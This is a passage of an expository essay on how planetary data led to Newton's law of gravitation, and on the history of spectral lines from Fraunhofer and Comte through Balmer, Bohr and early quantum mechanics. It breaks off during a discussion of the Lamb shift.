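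Copernicus's figures give powers from 1.35 to 1.63 when the planets are compared one pair at a time, so in 1543 a sceptic could reasonably have dismissed the law's power of 1.5 as a coincidence. By 1619, Kepler had much better distances, thanks to Brahe.

Kepler did not have a sound explanation for his third law. He later derived it from his theory of the Sun's force by assuming that a planet's density falls with the square root of its distance from the Sun. He had little reason to believe this except that it gave the right answer. The law was still an empirical formula, though it was accurate enough for Newton to use as evidence about gravity.

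## Whether planetary motions single out Newton's law of gravitation

Kepler's laws describe how the planets move but not why. In the *Principia* of 1687, Newton argued that the cause is gravity, a force by which any two bodies attract each other. Doubling either mass doubles the force, and doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter, so it is called an inverse-square law. Book III, in the English translation *The Mathematical Principles*, opens with a short list of phenomena, chiefly Kepler's second and third laws as they apply to planets and moons. Newton claimed to deduce the law of gravity from these.

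### From orbits to an inverse-square force

Newton first showed that the force on each planet points towards the Sun. A body with no force on it moves in a straight line at a steady speed. The line from any fixed point to the body then sweeps out equal areas in equal times, because the triangles it sweeps out in successive equal intervals have equal bases and the same height. A force towards the point doesn't change this rate, but a sideways force does. The planets sweep out equal areas in equal times about the Sun, so the forces on them must point towards it.

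Kepler's third law shows how the force weakens with distance. A planet on a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². If T² grows as r³, the acceleration falls as 1/r². More generally, if the period grows as r^k, the force falls as:

1 / r^(2k − 1)

Even Copernicus's figures, in which a planet's period grows as about the 1.48th power of its distance from the Sun, imply a force that falls as 1/r^1.96. A modern calculation quoted in Discover's *The Inverse-What Law?* used only the positions and velocities of the eight planets at one moment in 2009, and put the exponent between 1.989 and 2.052. The calculation assumed that the force points at the Sun and varies as some power of the distance.

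Real orbits are not circles, so Newton added a sharper test. Suppose the force falls as 1/r^n and a planet is slightly off a circular orbit. If x is its small displacement from the circle's radius and ω is the rate at which it goes round, the planet's sideways motion and the pull of the Sun combine to give:

x″ = −(3 − n)ω²x

Here x″ is the acceleration of x. The planet therefore swings in and out √(3 − n) times per revolution, and returns to its nearest point after turning through:

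360° / √(3 − n)

If the force falls off as 1/rⁿ with n = 2, a planet travels exactly 360° between successive closest approaches to the Sun, so its orbit keeps its orientation. For n = 2.01 the angle is 361.8°, which would turn the Earth's orbit halfway round in a century. Astronomers saw no such rotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* points out that even a tiny shift builds up over many revolutions, so the orbit is a sensitive test of the exponent. This test applies to one orbit at a time, so Newton still needed Kepler's third law to show that a single force, centred on the Sun, governs all the planets.

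### Comparing the Moon with a falling stone

So far, this force could have been one that acts only in the heavens. To connect it with ordinary weight, Newton compared the Moon with a falling stone. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if the Earth's gravity follows an inverse-square law, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of the rate of a stone falling near the surface.

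Newton took the Earth's circumference as 123,249,600 Paris feet (a Paris foot is about 32.5 centimetres) and the Moon's period as 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes, or 39,343 minutes. The Moon therefore covers about 187,960 feet a minute. Its path curves away from a straight line by:

(distance travelled)² / (2 × radius of orbit) = 15.01 feet in one minute

The force should be 60² times stronger at the Earth's surface than at the Moon. A falling body covers 60² times less distance in a second than in a minute, so a stone should fall as far in its first second as the Moon falls in a minute, which is 15.01 feet. Christiaan Huygens had found the actual figure, 15.10 feet, from the length of a pendulum that beats seconds. In modern units, the Moon's acceleration is 0.00271 metres per second squared, and 1/3,600 of surface gravity is 0.00273.

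Newton published a closer match, within about one part in 6,500, by allowing for the Sun's pull on the Moon, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his allowance was twice the value he gave later in the same book. The smaller value leaves a gap of about 0.3 per cent. The Moon's distance was not known well enough to justify such precision, because most of the estimates Newton listed ran from 59 to a little over 60 radii, and a change of one radius alters the comparison by 5 per cent. Still, a 5 per cent error would change the exponent by only about 0.01, so the test was strong even without the closer match.

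Newton argued that if the force on the Moon were not gravity, both forces would act on a stone near the ground, and it would fall about 30 feet in the first second. It falls only about 15 feet, so he concluded that the two forces are the same.

### What the planets could not supply

Newton's comparison of the Moon's motion with a falling stone's depended on a recent survey of the Earth. Astronomers could find the Moon's distance in Earth radii from angles alone, but the comparison required the Earth's size in feet. *Newton's two 'Moon-tests'* traces Newton's figure to Jean Picard, who had measured about 69 English miles to a degree of latitude. With an older value of 60 miles, the Moon's calculated fall would have been 13 per cent too small.

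Newton also had to show that gravity pulls on matter in proportion to its mass, whatever it is made of. To test this by experiment, he hung two identical wooden boxes on 11-foot threads, filled one with wood, put an equal weight of gold in the other, and watched them swing together for a long time. He repeated the experiment with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. He reckoned he would have noticed a difference of one part in a thousand. He thought the orbits of Jupiter's moons gave an equally precise test for the Sun's pull, but he overestimated the effect of an unequal pull on those orbits by a factor of more than eighty.

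Comets can be observed in parts of space that no planet crosses. They pass the Sun at steep angles to the planets' orbits, and some go round in the opposite direction. Newton fitted a curved path to the comet of 1680–81, assuming that the same inverse-square force acted on it throughout. In the third edition of the *Principia* he did the same for a comet of 1723, which James Bradley had observed carefully, and no calculated position was off by more than an arcminute. This success also counted heavily against the rival theory that a swirling fluid carries the planets round, because comets cut across the supposed currents without slowing down.

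Two parts of the law went beyond all this evidence. Newton assumed that if the Sun pulls Jupiter, Jupiter pulls the Sun equally hard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huygens preferred to think that an unseen medium pushed on Jupiter, in which case the medium could take up the reaction instead of the Sun. Newton also claimed that every particle of matter attracts every other. In the *Principia*, only his results for the Earth's shape and for how surface gravity varies with latitude depended on that claim. Expeditions tested these results in the 1730s and 1740s, including one to Lapland that helped show that the Earth is flattened at the poles. Old planetary records could not have tested the claim, since a planet's orbit is almost the same whether the Sun attracts as a whole or particle by particle.

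### Duhem's objection

Under Newton's law of gravitation, planets attract one another, so they cannot follow Kepler's laws exactly. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem concluded that Newton could not have derived his law from Kepler's, because it "formally contradicts these laws".

Newton reasoned from approximations, and he proved that in his main steps, premises that are only approximately true lead to conclusions that are approximately true. If an orbit nearly keeps its orientation, the force varies nearly as the inverse square of the distance. If a planet sweeps out nearly equal areas in equal times, the force on it points nearly at the Sun.

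The same reasoning explains why Newton left Kepler's ellipse out of his list of phenomena. A force that grows in proportion to distance also produces ellipses, but with the Sun at the centre instead of at a focus. For an orbit as round as that of Venus, the centre and the focus almost coincide. A nearly elliptical orbit is therefore compatible with very different forces, which made Kepler's law of ellipses less useful to Newton here than Kepler's other laws.

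Newton went from a nearly inverse-square force to an exact one by relying on a rule of method, which says that scientists should treat a well-supported general law as exact, or very nearly so, until new phenomena require a correction. Under the exact law, Kepler's laws would hold perfectly if the Sun stayed at rest and the planets did not affect one another. Any departure from them must then have a physical cause that astronomers can look for, as they did in the long sequence of corrections that Smith describes.

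This answer does not refute Duhem's second objection. Because Kepler's laws are approximate, infinitely many force laws agree with them, so Brahe's observations "permit the theorist to choose" Newton's law but do not require it. Duhem thought the real support came later, when astronomers calculated the small departures from Kepler's laws and found that they matched observations. He was right about this, though the two most troublesome departures took a lot of work to account for.

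### The Moon's apogee

The Moon's orbit rotates by about 3° each month, so its farthest point from the Earth, the apogee, completes a circuit in about nine years. If the Earth's pull were the only force, this rotation would imply that the pull weakens with distance to the power of about 2.016, rather than the 2 in Newton's law. Newton attributed the difference to the Sun, but his calculation of the Sun's effect accounted for only about half of the rotation.

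In the 1740s three of Europe's best mathematicians, Alexis Clairaut, Leonhard Euler and Jean le Rond d'Alembert, tried again to calculate the motion of the Moon's apogee from Newton's law. *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022) gives the result as 1°31′28″ per revolution, again about half the observed value. *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* (Bodenmann 2010) reports that Clairaut told a public meeting of the Paris Academy in November 1747 that the inverse-square law was wrong, and proposed an extra term that mattered only at short distances. Euler agreed that the law needed correcting but objected that Clairaut's term would be too large for Mercury. D'Alembert suggested a magnetic force from the Moon.

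On 17 May 1749 Clairaut withdrew his claim. He had found that some terms he had left out as negligible were large. A textbook's *Historical note* explains that the calculation takes the form of a series that settles down very slowly. With m as the ratio of the month to the year, about 0.075, and leaving aside small corrections for the shape and tilt of the orbits, the advance per revolution is:

360° × (¾m² + (225/32)m³ + (4071/128)m⁴ + …)

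| Terms included | Advance per revolution |
|---|---|
| First | 1.5° |
| First two | 2.6° |
| First three | 2.9° |
| First four | 3.0° |

The powers of m shrink quickly, but their coefficients grow, so the second term is 70 per cent as large as the first. A residual of 50 per cent that had looked like strong evidence against the law came entirely from stopping the calculation too soon. Removing it required no better observations of the Moon. For 62 years after the *Principia*, the data had agreed with the theory, but mathematicians had been unable to show it.

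### Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds

Mercury's residual was far smaller, and no calculation removed it. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) breaks down the motion of Mercury's nearest point to the Sun, which is about 5,600 arcseconds a century as seen from the Earth. A slow wobble in the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,026 of these and the other planets for 531, with Venus contributing more than half of the planets' share, which leaves about 43. Urbain Le Verrier put the excess at 38 in 1859, and *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that Simon Newcomb raised it to 43 in 1882 with more data and better calculations.

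Le Verrier had already explained an anomaly in the motion of Uranus by calculating where an unseen planet should be, and observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. For Mercury he proposed another planet, closer to the Sun, which people named Vulcan. But *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) shows that the 43 arcseconds fix only a combination of Vulcan's mass and its distance from the Sun, so many different planets could have accounted for them. If Vulcan were well inside Mercury's orbit, halving its distance from the Sun would require about four times the mass to produce the same effect.

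The American astronomer Asaph Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, changed the law instead. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions a century, so 43 arcseconds is about 0.104 arcseconds per revolution. A full circle has 1,296,000 arcseconds, and the formula for returning orbits gives:

n ≈ 2 + 2 × 0.104 / 1,296,000 ≈ 2.00000016

Observations of Mercury's perihelion could not distinguish Hall's exponent from a Vulcan with a suitably chosen mass and orbit. The law could also be changed in other ways. *When effective theories predict* (2011) describes two imaginary theorists who add a small correction to Newton's theory well before Einstein, fit it to Mercury's motion, and perhaps estimate its rough size in advance.

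General relativity gives an advance per revolution, in radians, of:

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

In Einstein's formula, G is the constant of gravitation, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's long axis and e is its eccentricity. For Mercury the formula gives 43 arcseconds a century. Hall had chosen his exponent to match Mercury's motion, whereas Einstein's formula contains only quantities that physicists had already measured for other reasons.

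The three explanations differ in what they imply elsewhere. Vulcan should have been visible crossing the Sun or during an eclipse. Hall noted that observers had reported such planets in 1859 and 1878 but that nobody had confirmed them, and that such bodies would also disturb the other planets. His own exponent should shift every orbit by the same amount per revolution, unlike general relativity:

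| Planet | Hall's exponent (arcseconds a century) | General relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 | 43 |
| Venus | 17 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 10 | 3.8 |
| Mars | 5.5 | 1.4 |

Berche and Medina report that Hall's exponent worsened the results for the other planets. Venus was not much help, because its orbit is so round that its nearest point to the Sun is hard to locate. The Moon was a better test. It makes 1,337 revolutions a century, so Hall's exponent would add about 139 arcseconds to the motion of its apogee. Early in the twentieth century, Ernest Brown made the calculation that Clairaut had failed at in 1747 precise enough to rule out this extra motion. Observations of a body that Hall's exponent was not devised to explain thus eliminated one rival to Newton's law. General relativity also had to pass a test outside the planetary records, the bending of starlight.

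Planetary motions singled out Newton's law only to a certain precision, and only among the alternatives people had thought of. The true law was not among the forces Newton considered, and he could not have reached it by refining the exponent of distance.

### Whether Galileo could have found the law

If the inverse-square law needs so little data, someone might have found it long before 1687. The historian Gennady Gorelik (2023) argues in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611* that Galileo could have derived it using only his law of falling bodies and elementary geometry.

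Imagine firing a cannonball horizontally from a mountain so fast that the ground curves away as quickly as the ball drops. In a short time t it drops gt²/2, where g is the acceleration of a falling body, while a circle of radius R curves away by V²t²/(2R) at speed V. The two are equal when:

V = √(gR)

Near the Earth's surface, a circular orbit requires a speed of about 8 kilometres per second. If gravitational acceleration, g, were the same at the Moon's distance, the Moon would have to travel at about 60 kilometres per second, but it actually travels at about 1. Galileo could have inferred that g is about 3,600 times weaker there and noticed that 3,600 is the square of 60, the Moon's distance in Earth radii. He could then have checked this inverse-square rule on the moons of Jupiter, which he had discovered in 1610, and on the planets.

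Gorelik uses rounded modern values and says that the historical ones differed from them by much less than a factor of ten. That tolerance is too loose for an argument that depends on recognising a square. An error of a factor of two in g would change 3,600 to 1,800 or 7,200, and the exponent from 2 to 1.83 or 2.17. The figure Galileo published for falling bodies in 1632 was about half the true rate. The moons of Jupiter could still have given the right exponent, since comparing their orbits with one another does not involve g.

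The next step in the scenario has a worse problem. Gorelik has Galileo calculate that Jupiter's pull is about 300 times the Earth's and the Sun's about 300,000 times, and conclude that the pull depends on the amount of matter. These figures vary with the cube of the Sun's distance, which astronomers of the time put about twenty times too low. With their value, Galileo would have found the Sun's pull to be only about 40 times the Earth's, and Jupiter's nearly 30 times weaker than the Earth's. He would have had no obvious reason to think that larger bodies pull harder.

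Galileo also disliked the idea of attraction. He classed the Moon's influence over the tides with occult properties, and was astonished that Kepler, of all people, had accepted it. Gorelik acknowledges this and says the route looks natural mainly to people who learned about gravity and satellites at school.

The argument makes it plausible that someone in 1611, 76 years before the *Principia*, could have proposed that gravity weakens with the square of distance. But the evidence needed to select universal gravitation came later. Picard's survey, Newton's pendulum experiments and the comet of 1680–81 all date from the twenty or so years before the book, and the measurements that tested whether every particle attracts came after it.

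## Spectral lines from Comte's denial to quantum mechanics

Kepler and Newton worked from the positions of the planets. Starlight also carries evidence of what stars are made of, and astronomers recorded that evidence for decades before anyone could interpret it. A prism spreads light into a *spectrum*, a band of colours ordered by wavelength. In 1802 William Wollaston passed sunlight through a narrow slit and a prism and saw seven dark lines across the colours.

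Joseph von Fraunhofer, a Bavarian lens maker, found hundreds more lines in 1814. According to the science-education site SHiPS, he was measuring how glass refracts light when he noticed a bright double line in the spectrum of a lamp. Flames of alcohol and sulphur had it too, so he looked for it in sunlight. He found a dark double line in the same place, which he labelled D, among a great many others. New World Encyclopedia's *Joseph von Fraunhofer* puts the total at 574. He later found that bright stars such as Sirius and Betelgeuse have different patterns of lines from each other, although they share a few, including D.

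### What Comte ruled out

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in *Cours de philosophie positive* that astronomers could find the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but that "we shall never be able by any means to study their chemical composition" (translation from the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*). He said the same of their average temperatures.

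Comte reasoned that people can perceive the stars only by sight and cannot experiment on them. He concluded that astronomers can measure only angles and times, which is enough for geometry and mechanics but not for chemistry.

Comte was more careful than his reputation suggests. He warned that anyone who tries to fix the exact limits of a science will almost inevitably put them too near or too far. He also expected astronomers to measure the distances of several stars before long, and Bessel announced the first three years later. Comte thought astronomers would sooner or later answer any question that depends only on visual observations, however indirect. He said they should give up a question if it clearly needs some other kind of investigation, and suspend judgement if they cannot tell.

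Comte's rule limited knowledge of the stars to what visual observations could provide. He misapplied it to their chemistry, which turned out to depend only on such observations. Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, thinks Comte had not read Fraunhofer's papers, which already contained small clues that he was wrong. A careful reader might have suspended judgement, but could not have worked out what the Sun contains, because a map of dark lines does not show which substance causes which line.

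### How Kirchhoff and Bunsen identified the lines

Gustav Kirchhoff, whose work on heat radiation Planck later built on, linked spectral lines to particular metals with the chemist Robert Bunsen in Heidelberg. Their *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra* (1860) describes melting a bead of a metal's salt onto a platinum wire, holding it in the hot, almost colourless flame of Bunsen's gas burner, and viewing the light through a prism. To check that the bright lines belonged to the metal, they varied the compound and the flame, testing chlorides, bromides, iodides, oxides, sulphates and carbonates in flames ranging from burning alcohol to hydrogen. Each metal's lines stayed in the same places.

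Kirchhoff and Bunsen's method was very sensitive. They exploded three milligrams of a sodium compound in the far corner of a room, and within minutes the flame by the prism turned yellow and showed a strong sodium line. They calculated that the eye could detect less than a third of a millionth of a milligram. Air usually contains enough salt to produce the line, which helps explain why Fraunhofer had seen it in flames of alcohol and sulphur. Because the line appeared in almost every flame, it was hard to connect with any one substance.

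Kirchhoff also explained why the Sun's lines are dark. A glowing gas absorbs the same wavelengths that it emits, so its bright lines turn dark when a strong enough source of continuous light is behind it. The two men sent sunlight through a flame containing lithium, and lithium's bright red line turned black. The dark lines in sunlight must therefore come from gases in the Sun's outer layers. Kirchhoff had identified sodium there from the D lines in 1859, and he soon added iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium.

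Fraunhofer published his map in 1817, 42 years before this interpretation of it. Further study of the map could not have produced the interpretation sooner, because somebody had to heat a known substance and see where its lines fell. Prisms and flames were available much earlier, though Bunsen's burner made the work easier. The main things missing were a systematic experiment and the idea of doing one.

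### Hydrogen on the Harvard plates

Kirchhoff's method showed which elements a star contains but not how much of each. The obvious guess, that strong lines mean a common element, is wrong, because an atom can absorb a given wavelength only if it is in the right state. Hydrogen's visible lines in starlight come from atoms that already have 10.2 electronvolts more than the minimum energy (an electronvolt is a convenient unit for energies inside atoms). At temperature T, the number of such atoms for each hydrogen atom with the minimum energy is:

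4e^(−10.2/kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per degree. At the Sun's surface temperature, about 5,800 degrees above absolute zero, this comes to one atom in 180 million. At 10,000 degrees, roughly the temperature of Sirius, it is one in 35,000. Sirius can therefore have much stronger hydrogen lines than the Sun without containing a larger share of hydrogen.

In 1920 the Indian physicist Meghnad Saha worked out what fraction of atoms lose an electron at a given temperature and pressure. Others extended his theory, and Cecilia Payne used it in her 1925 doctoral thesis at Harvard, whose observatory had been photographing the spectra of stars since the 1880s. She looked for stars in which a line was barely visible. Suppose two elements each have a barely visible line, but one atom in a hundred of the first element can produce its line and only one in a million of the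 second. If a barely visible line requires the same number of absorbing atoms for each element, the second element must be 10,000 times as common.

Payne estimated the amounts of 18 elements and found that stars of different types have much the same composition. She found hydrogen to be about a million times as abundant as metals such as aluminium, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Century Ago, Pioneering Astrophysicist Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin Showed Us What Stars Are*. Astronomers then believed that the stars were made of much the same material as the Earth. Henry Norris Russell of Princeton, the leading authority, read a draft and told her the hydrogen result was "clearly impossible". Harvard Plate Stacks' *Education and Doctoral Thesis* records that she published the figures for hydrogen and helium but commented that they were "almost certainly not real".

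Russell had some reason for caution. Hearnshaw notes that Payne's figure for hydrogen came from very strong lines, which are a poor guide to the number of atoms. But after analysing the Sun's spectrum himself, Russell concluded in July 1929 that the great abundance of hydrogen "can hardly be doubted", citing Payne's work, according to Cosmos' *This week in science history*. In 1934 the German astrophysicist Albrecht Unsöld still proposed a Sun with only about 14 hydrogen atoms for each metal atom, because he thought metals made its gases opaque. In 1939 Rupert Wildt pointed out that hydrogen atoms with an extra electron could make the gases opaque instead. A year later, Bengt Strömgren calculated that the Sun has between 1,000 and 16,000 hydrogen atoms for each metal atom.

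The plates contained evidence that nobody could use until Saha's theory existed, and Payne used that evidence within five years of the theory. This is a good example of a discovery held up by a missing theory, but the theory depended on laboratory measurements of how much energy it takes to remove an electron from each kind of atom.

### Balmer's four lines

Hydrogen also provides a very small fixed dataset, the wavelengths of its four prominent visible lines. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström published them in 1868.

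Physicists had been looking for simple ratios between the frequencies of spectral lines, like those between the notes of a vibrating string. Hydrogen seemed promising because its first, second and fourth lines have frequencies in the ratio 20:27:32. But MacTutor reports that in 1881 Arthur Schuster showed that this approach was inadequate.

Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, looked instead for a number that would divide simply into all four wavelengths. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), describes finding 3645.6 ångströms, which has to be multiplied by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. These fractions look irregular until 4/3 becomes 16/12 and 9/8 becomes 36/32. The numerators are then 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is smaller by 4:

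wavelength = 3645.6 × m² / (m² − 4)

For m = 3 to 6, the formula fits Ångström's measurements to within about one part in 40,000, although it has only one adjustable constant. For m = 7, it gives a line that Balmer did not know. He supposed that either hydrogen did not normally emit this line or the formula did not always hold. A colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, then told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had measured further hydrogen lines, some in the light of white stars. The table compares the formula with Ångström's four measurements and Vogel's next five.

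| m | Formula (ångströms) | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 4860.80 | 4860.74 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 | −0.7 |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887 | −1.6 |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 3797.53 | 3795 | −2.5 |
| 11 | 3770.24 | 3769 | −1.2 |

Most of the later differences were Vogel's errors, since modern measurements of those five lines are all about 0.4 ångströms above the formula's values. Old records had thus confirmed the formula on lines its author had not used to find it. Finding the formula required only arithmetic and Ångström's wavelengths, so its waiting time was 17 years.

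Balmer's attempt to go further shows how little four lines can settle. He suggested replacing the 4 in his formula with n², where n is any whole number, and keeping 3645.6. For n = 3 and m = 4 this gives a line at 8,333 ångströms. The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg wrote the law for the reciprocal of the wavelength instead:

1/wavelength = R (1/2² − 1/m²)

With R = 4/3645.6 per ångström, this is the same formula as Balmer's. But replacing the 2 with 3 now gives a line at 18,749 ångströms, and in 1908 Friedrich Paschen found an infrared line almost exactly there. Balmer's and Rydberg's versions agree on every line of the original series, so no further measurements of it could have shown which version to extend.

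### Why an explanation took 28 years

Balmer's formula described hydrogen's lines, but nobody explained why hydrogen has them until the Danish physicist Niels Bohr did in 1913. Studying the lines more would probably not have helped, because however many astronomers measured, the formula reduced them all to a single constant, R. In Bohr's theory, R depends on the electron's mass and charge, Planck's constant and the speed of light, and nobody could have recovered those four quantities from one number.

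The discoveries needed to explain spectral lines came from experiments on other things. J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897 in the rays inside vacuum tubes. Planck found his constant in 1900 from measurements of heat radiation, and Rutherford inferred the nucleus in 1911 from alpha particles that bounced back off metal.

Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, explains why he needed Planck's constant, h. Nothing in Rutherford's atom fixed its size, because the masses and charges of its parts cannot by themselves combine to give a length. With h they can: h²/(4π²me²), where m and e are the electron's mass and charge, is about half an ångström, the right size for an atom. (The speed of light would also yield a length, but one nearly 20,000 times too small.)

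Others were already trying this combination. *Early Atomic Models* (Baily, 2012) describes how Arthur Haas put h into Thomson's atomic model in 1910, and how John Nicholson suggested in 1912 that an atom's angular momentum changes only in steps set by h. Nicholson assumed, however, that an atom emits light at the frequency at which its electrons orbit. Bohr objected that an electron's frequency would change as it lost energy, so it could not produce a sharp line.

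In January 1913 Bohr told Rutherford that his work did not deal with spectra. A colleague then asked how his theory accounted for the spectral formulas, and Bohr, who did not know them, looked them up. His draft of March 1913 derived Balmer's formula. He had known the formula for only weeks, and the nucleus had been known for only two years, so the 28-year wait for an explanation was probably due mainly to missing experiments. But Bohr's central idea, that the frequency of the emitted light differs from that of the electron's orbit, did not come from any of those experiments.

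### Bohr's derivation

According to the physics of the time, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate energy and spiral inwards. Bohr assumed that this does not happen. His theory of an atom with one electron comes down to three assumptions:

1. The electron can move only in certain orbits. In these it obeys ordinary mechanics but does not radiate.
2. When it drops from one orbit to another, the atom emits light of a single frequency ν, and the energy lost equals hν.
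3. In the permitted orbits, the electron's angular momentum (its mass times its speed times the radius) is a whole-number multiple of h/2π.

Let the nucleus have Z units of charge, and let the electron move at speed v in a circle of radius r. The electrical attraction keeps it in orbit, and assumption 3 restricts its motion:

mv²/r = Ze²/r²

mvr = nh/2π

Eliminating v gives the radius:

r = n²h² / (4π²mZe²)

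The total energy of the orbit is −Ze²/2r, so the permitted energies are:

Eₙ = −2π²mZ²e⁴ / (n²h²)

Dividing the difference between two of these by h gives the frequency of the light:

ν = (2π²mZ²e⁴/h³) (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

For hydrogen, Z is 1, and setting n₁ = 2 produces Balmer's formula. The factor in front is Rydberg's constant multiplied by the speed of light. Bohr calculated it as 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, and the observed value was 3.290 × 10¹⁵. Errors in the measured constants could account for the 6 per cent gap. Experimenters had measured e and the ratio e/m, so the calculated value depends on the fifth power of e and the third power of h, and an error of 1 per cent in e alone would change it by 5 per cent. Modern values of the constants remove the gap.

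Bohr chose the third assumption partly to get the right answer. Later in the paper, he starts from the form of the hydrogen law and requires that in very large orbits, where ordinary electrodynamics works, the frequency of the light match the frequency of revolution. This fixes the constant at the same value. Balmer's formula therefore supplied the dependence on whole numbers, and Bohr's achievement was to calculate R from quantities others had measured in other ways.

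His theory also had consequences that nobody had built into it. Setting n₁ = 1 gave a series far in the ultraviolet, and Theodore Lyman observed two of its lines in 1914. The theory also explained why astronomers had seen 33 lines of Balmer's series in some celestial bodies while laboratory experiments had produced only 12. The radius of an orbit grows as n², so the atoms that produce the higher lines are so large that they can exist only in very thin gas.

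### The test with helium

In 1896 Edward Pickering, the director of Harvard College Observatory, announced a series of unfamiliar lines in the spectrum of the star ζ Puppis. *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (McEachern and Friedrich, 2024) traces the discovery to Williamina Fleming, who had measured the lines on a photographic plate taken in Peru two years earlier. Pickering first suggested an unknown element. In 1897 he attributed the lines to hydrogen, because Balmer's formula fits them if m can also be a half-integer, such as 2½ or 3½. The British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced some of the lines in 1912 in a tube containing hydrogen and helium, and he too thought hydrogen was the source.

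Bohr attributed them to helium that had lost one of its two electrons. The remaining electron circles a nucleus with two units of charge, so Z² = 4 and the formula becomes:

ν = 4cR (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here c is the speed of light. Dividing n₁ and n₂ by 2 absorbs the factor of 4, which explains the half-integers. Evan Evans, in Rutherford's laboratory, soon produced the lines in pure helium. Fowler replied that the ratio of the two constants was 4.0016, not 4, and his measurements were easily precise enough to show the difference.

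Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. In fact the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of mass, which has the same effect as replacing m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. Because helium's nucleus is about four times as heavy as hydrogen's, the ratio becomes:

4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163

Fowler accepted this. Bohr's correction for the moving nucleus left him no freedom to adjust the new number, because astronomers had long made the same correction for pairs of bodies in orbit and the masses of the nuclei were already available. Even so, the correction could look like another rescue after the event, since *The isotope effect* (2011) notes that the philosopher Imre Lakatos described Bohr's explanation of the lines as a "monster-adjustment". According to *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (2013), Fowler then worked backwards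 from the formula in 1914 to calculate that a hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, which is the modern value to four figures.

The old astronomical records could have suggested this test, but they were too imprecise to show whether the correction was right. McEachern and Friedrich calculate that one set of wavelengths Pickering published in 1897 would have given a ratio of 4.00101 and another 4.00011. Fowler's laboratory measurements were precise enough to settle the question.

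### Where the model failed

Rutherford noticed a difficulty before Bohr's paper appeared. The frequency of the light depends on the orbit where the electron ends up, so something would have to determine the frequency before the electron arrived. Bohr's model also gave no way to calculate how bright each line is, only rough arguments by comparison with ordinary electrodynamics.

Bohr's model gave wrong numbers once an atom had a second electron. If the two electrons of a helium atom share an orbit on opposite sides of the nucleus, the model predicts that removing one takes about 28.9 electronvolts. The measured figure is 24.6. Theorists tried more elaborate orbits in the early 1920s but still could not get helium right, and they had similar trouble with the way many spectral lines split in a magnetic field.

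In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up orbits, which nobody had observed. He worked instead with tables of the quantities that determine the frequencies and strengths of the lines, with a row and a column for each state of the atom. Max Born recognised these tables as matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. If q and p are the matrices for position and momentum, the new theory replaces Bohr's rule about orbits with:

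pq − qp = h/2πi

Here i is the square root of −1. Wolfgang Pauli derived the energies of hydrogen from this theory within months, using difficult algebra. In January 1926 Erwin Schrödinger obtained the same energies from an equation for a wave ψ spread around the nucleus. For the lowest state of hydrogen, where the wave is the same in every direction, the equation is:

−(h²/8π²m)(ψ″ + 2ψ′/r) − (e²/r)ψ = Eψ

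The marks on ψ are its first and second derivatives with respect to the distance r. If ψ fades with distance as e^(−r/a), with this e the base of natural logarithms, then the equation can hold at every distance only if the terms in 1/r cancel. That requires:

a = h² / (4π²me²)

E = −2π²me⁴/h²

These are Bohr's radius and Bohr's lowest energy, but they now follow from an equation that also applies to other atoms. In 1929 Egil Hylleraas used the equation to calculate the energy needed to remove an electron from helium and came within about 0.1 per cent of the measured value.

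None of this required new measurements of hydrogen. Bohr, Pauli and Schrödinger all arrived at the same hydrogen energies, so the positions of Balmer's lines could not show which theory was right. The fine structure of the lines could not show this either. Many hydrogen lines consist of several very close components, and in 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld had explained their spacing by applying relativity to elliptical orbits. Paul Dirac's relativistic quantum theory of 1928 gave exactly the same energies without any orbits. Physicists rejected the orbits because of evidence from helium, the strengths of spectral lines and the effects of magnetic fields, rather than hydrogen's wavelengths.

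### The Lamb shift

Dirac's theory implied that two states of hydrogen, 2S₁/₂ and 2P₁/₂, have exactly the same energy. During the 1930s some spectroscopists thought they saw a slight disagreement with the theory in the structure of hydrogen's red line, while others found none.

The optical measurements were close to their limit. The real difference corresponds to a frequency of about 1,058 megahertz, which would shift the red line by only 0.015 ångströms, several times less than the errors in Ångström's wavelengths. Better instruments could measure such a small shift, but the line is blurred by the motion of the atoms. Light from atoms moving towards the observer arrives at a slightly higher frequency, and light from atoms moving away at a slightly lower one. At room temperature this spreads the red line over about 5,700 megahertz, more than five times the difference the spectroscopists were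 looking for. Cooling the gas narrowed the line, but not enough to settle the argument.

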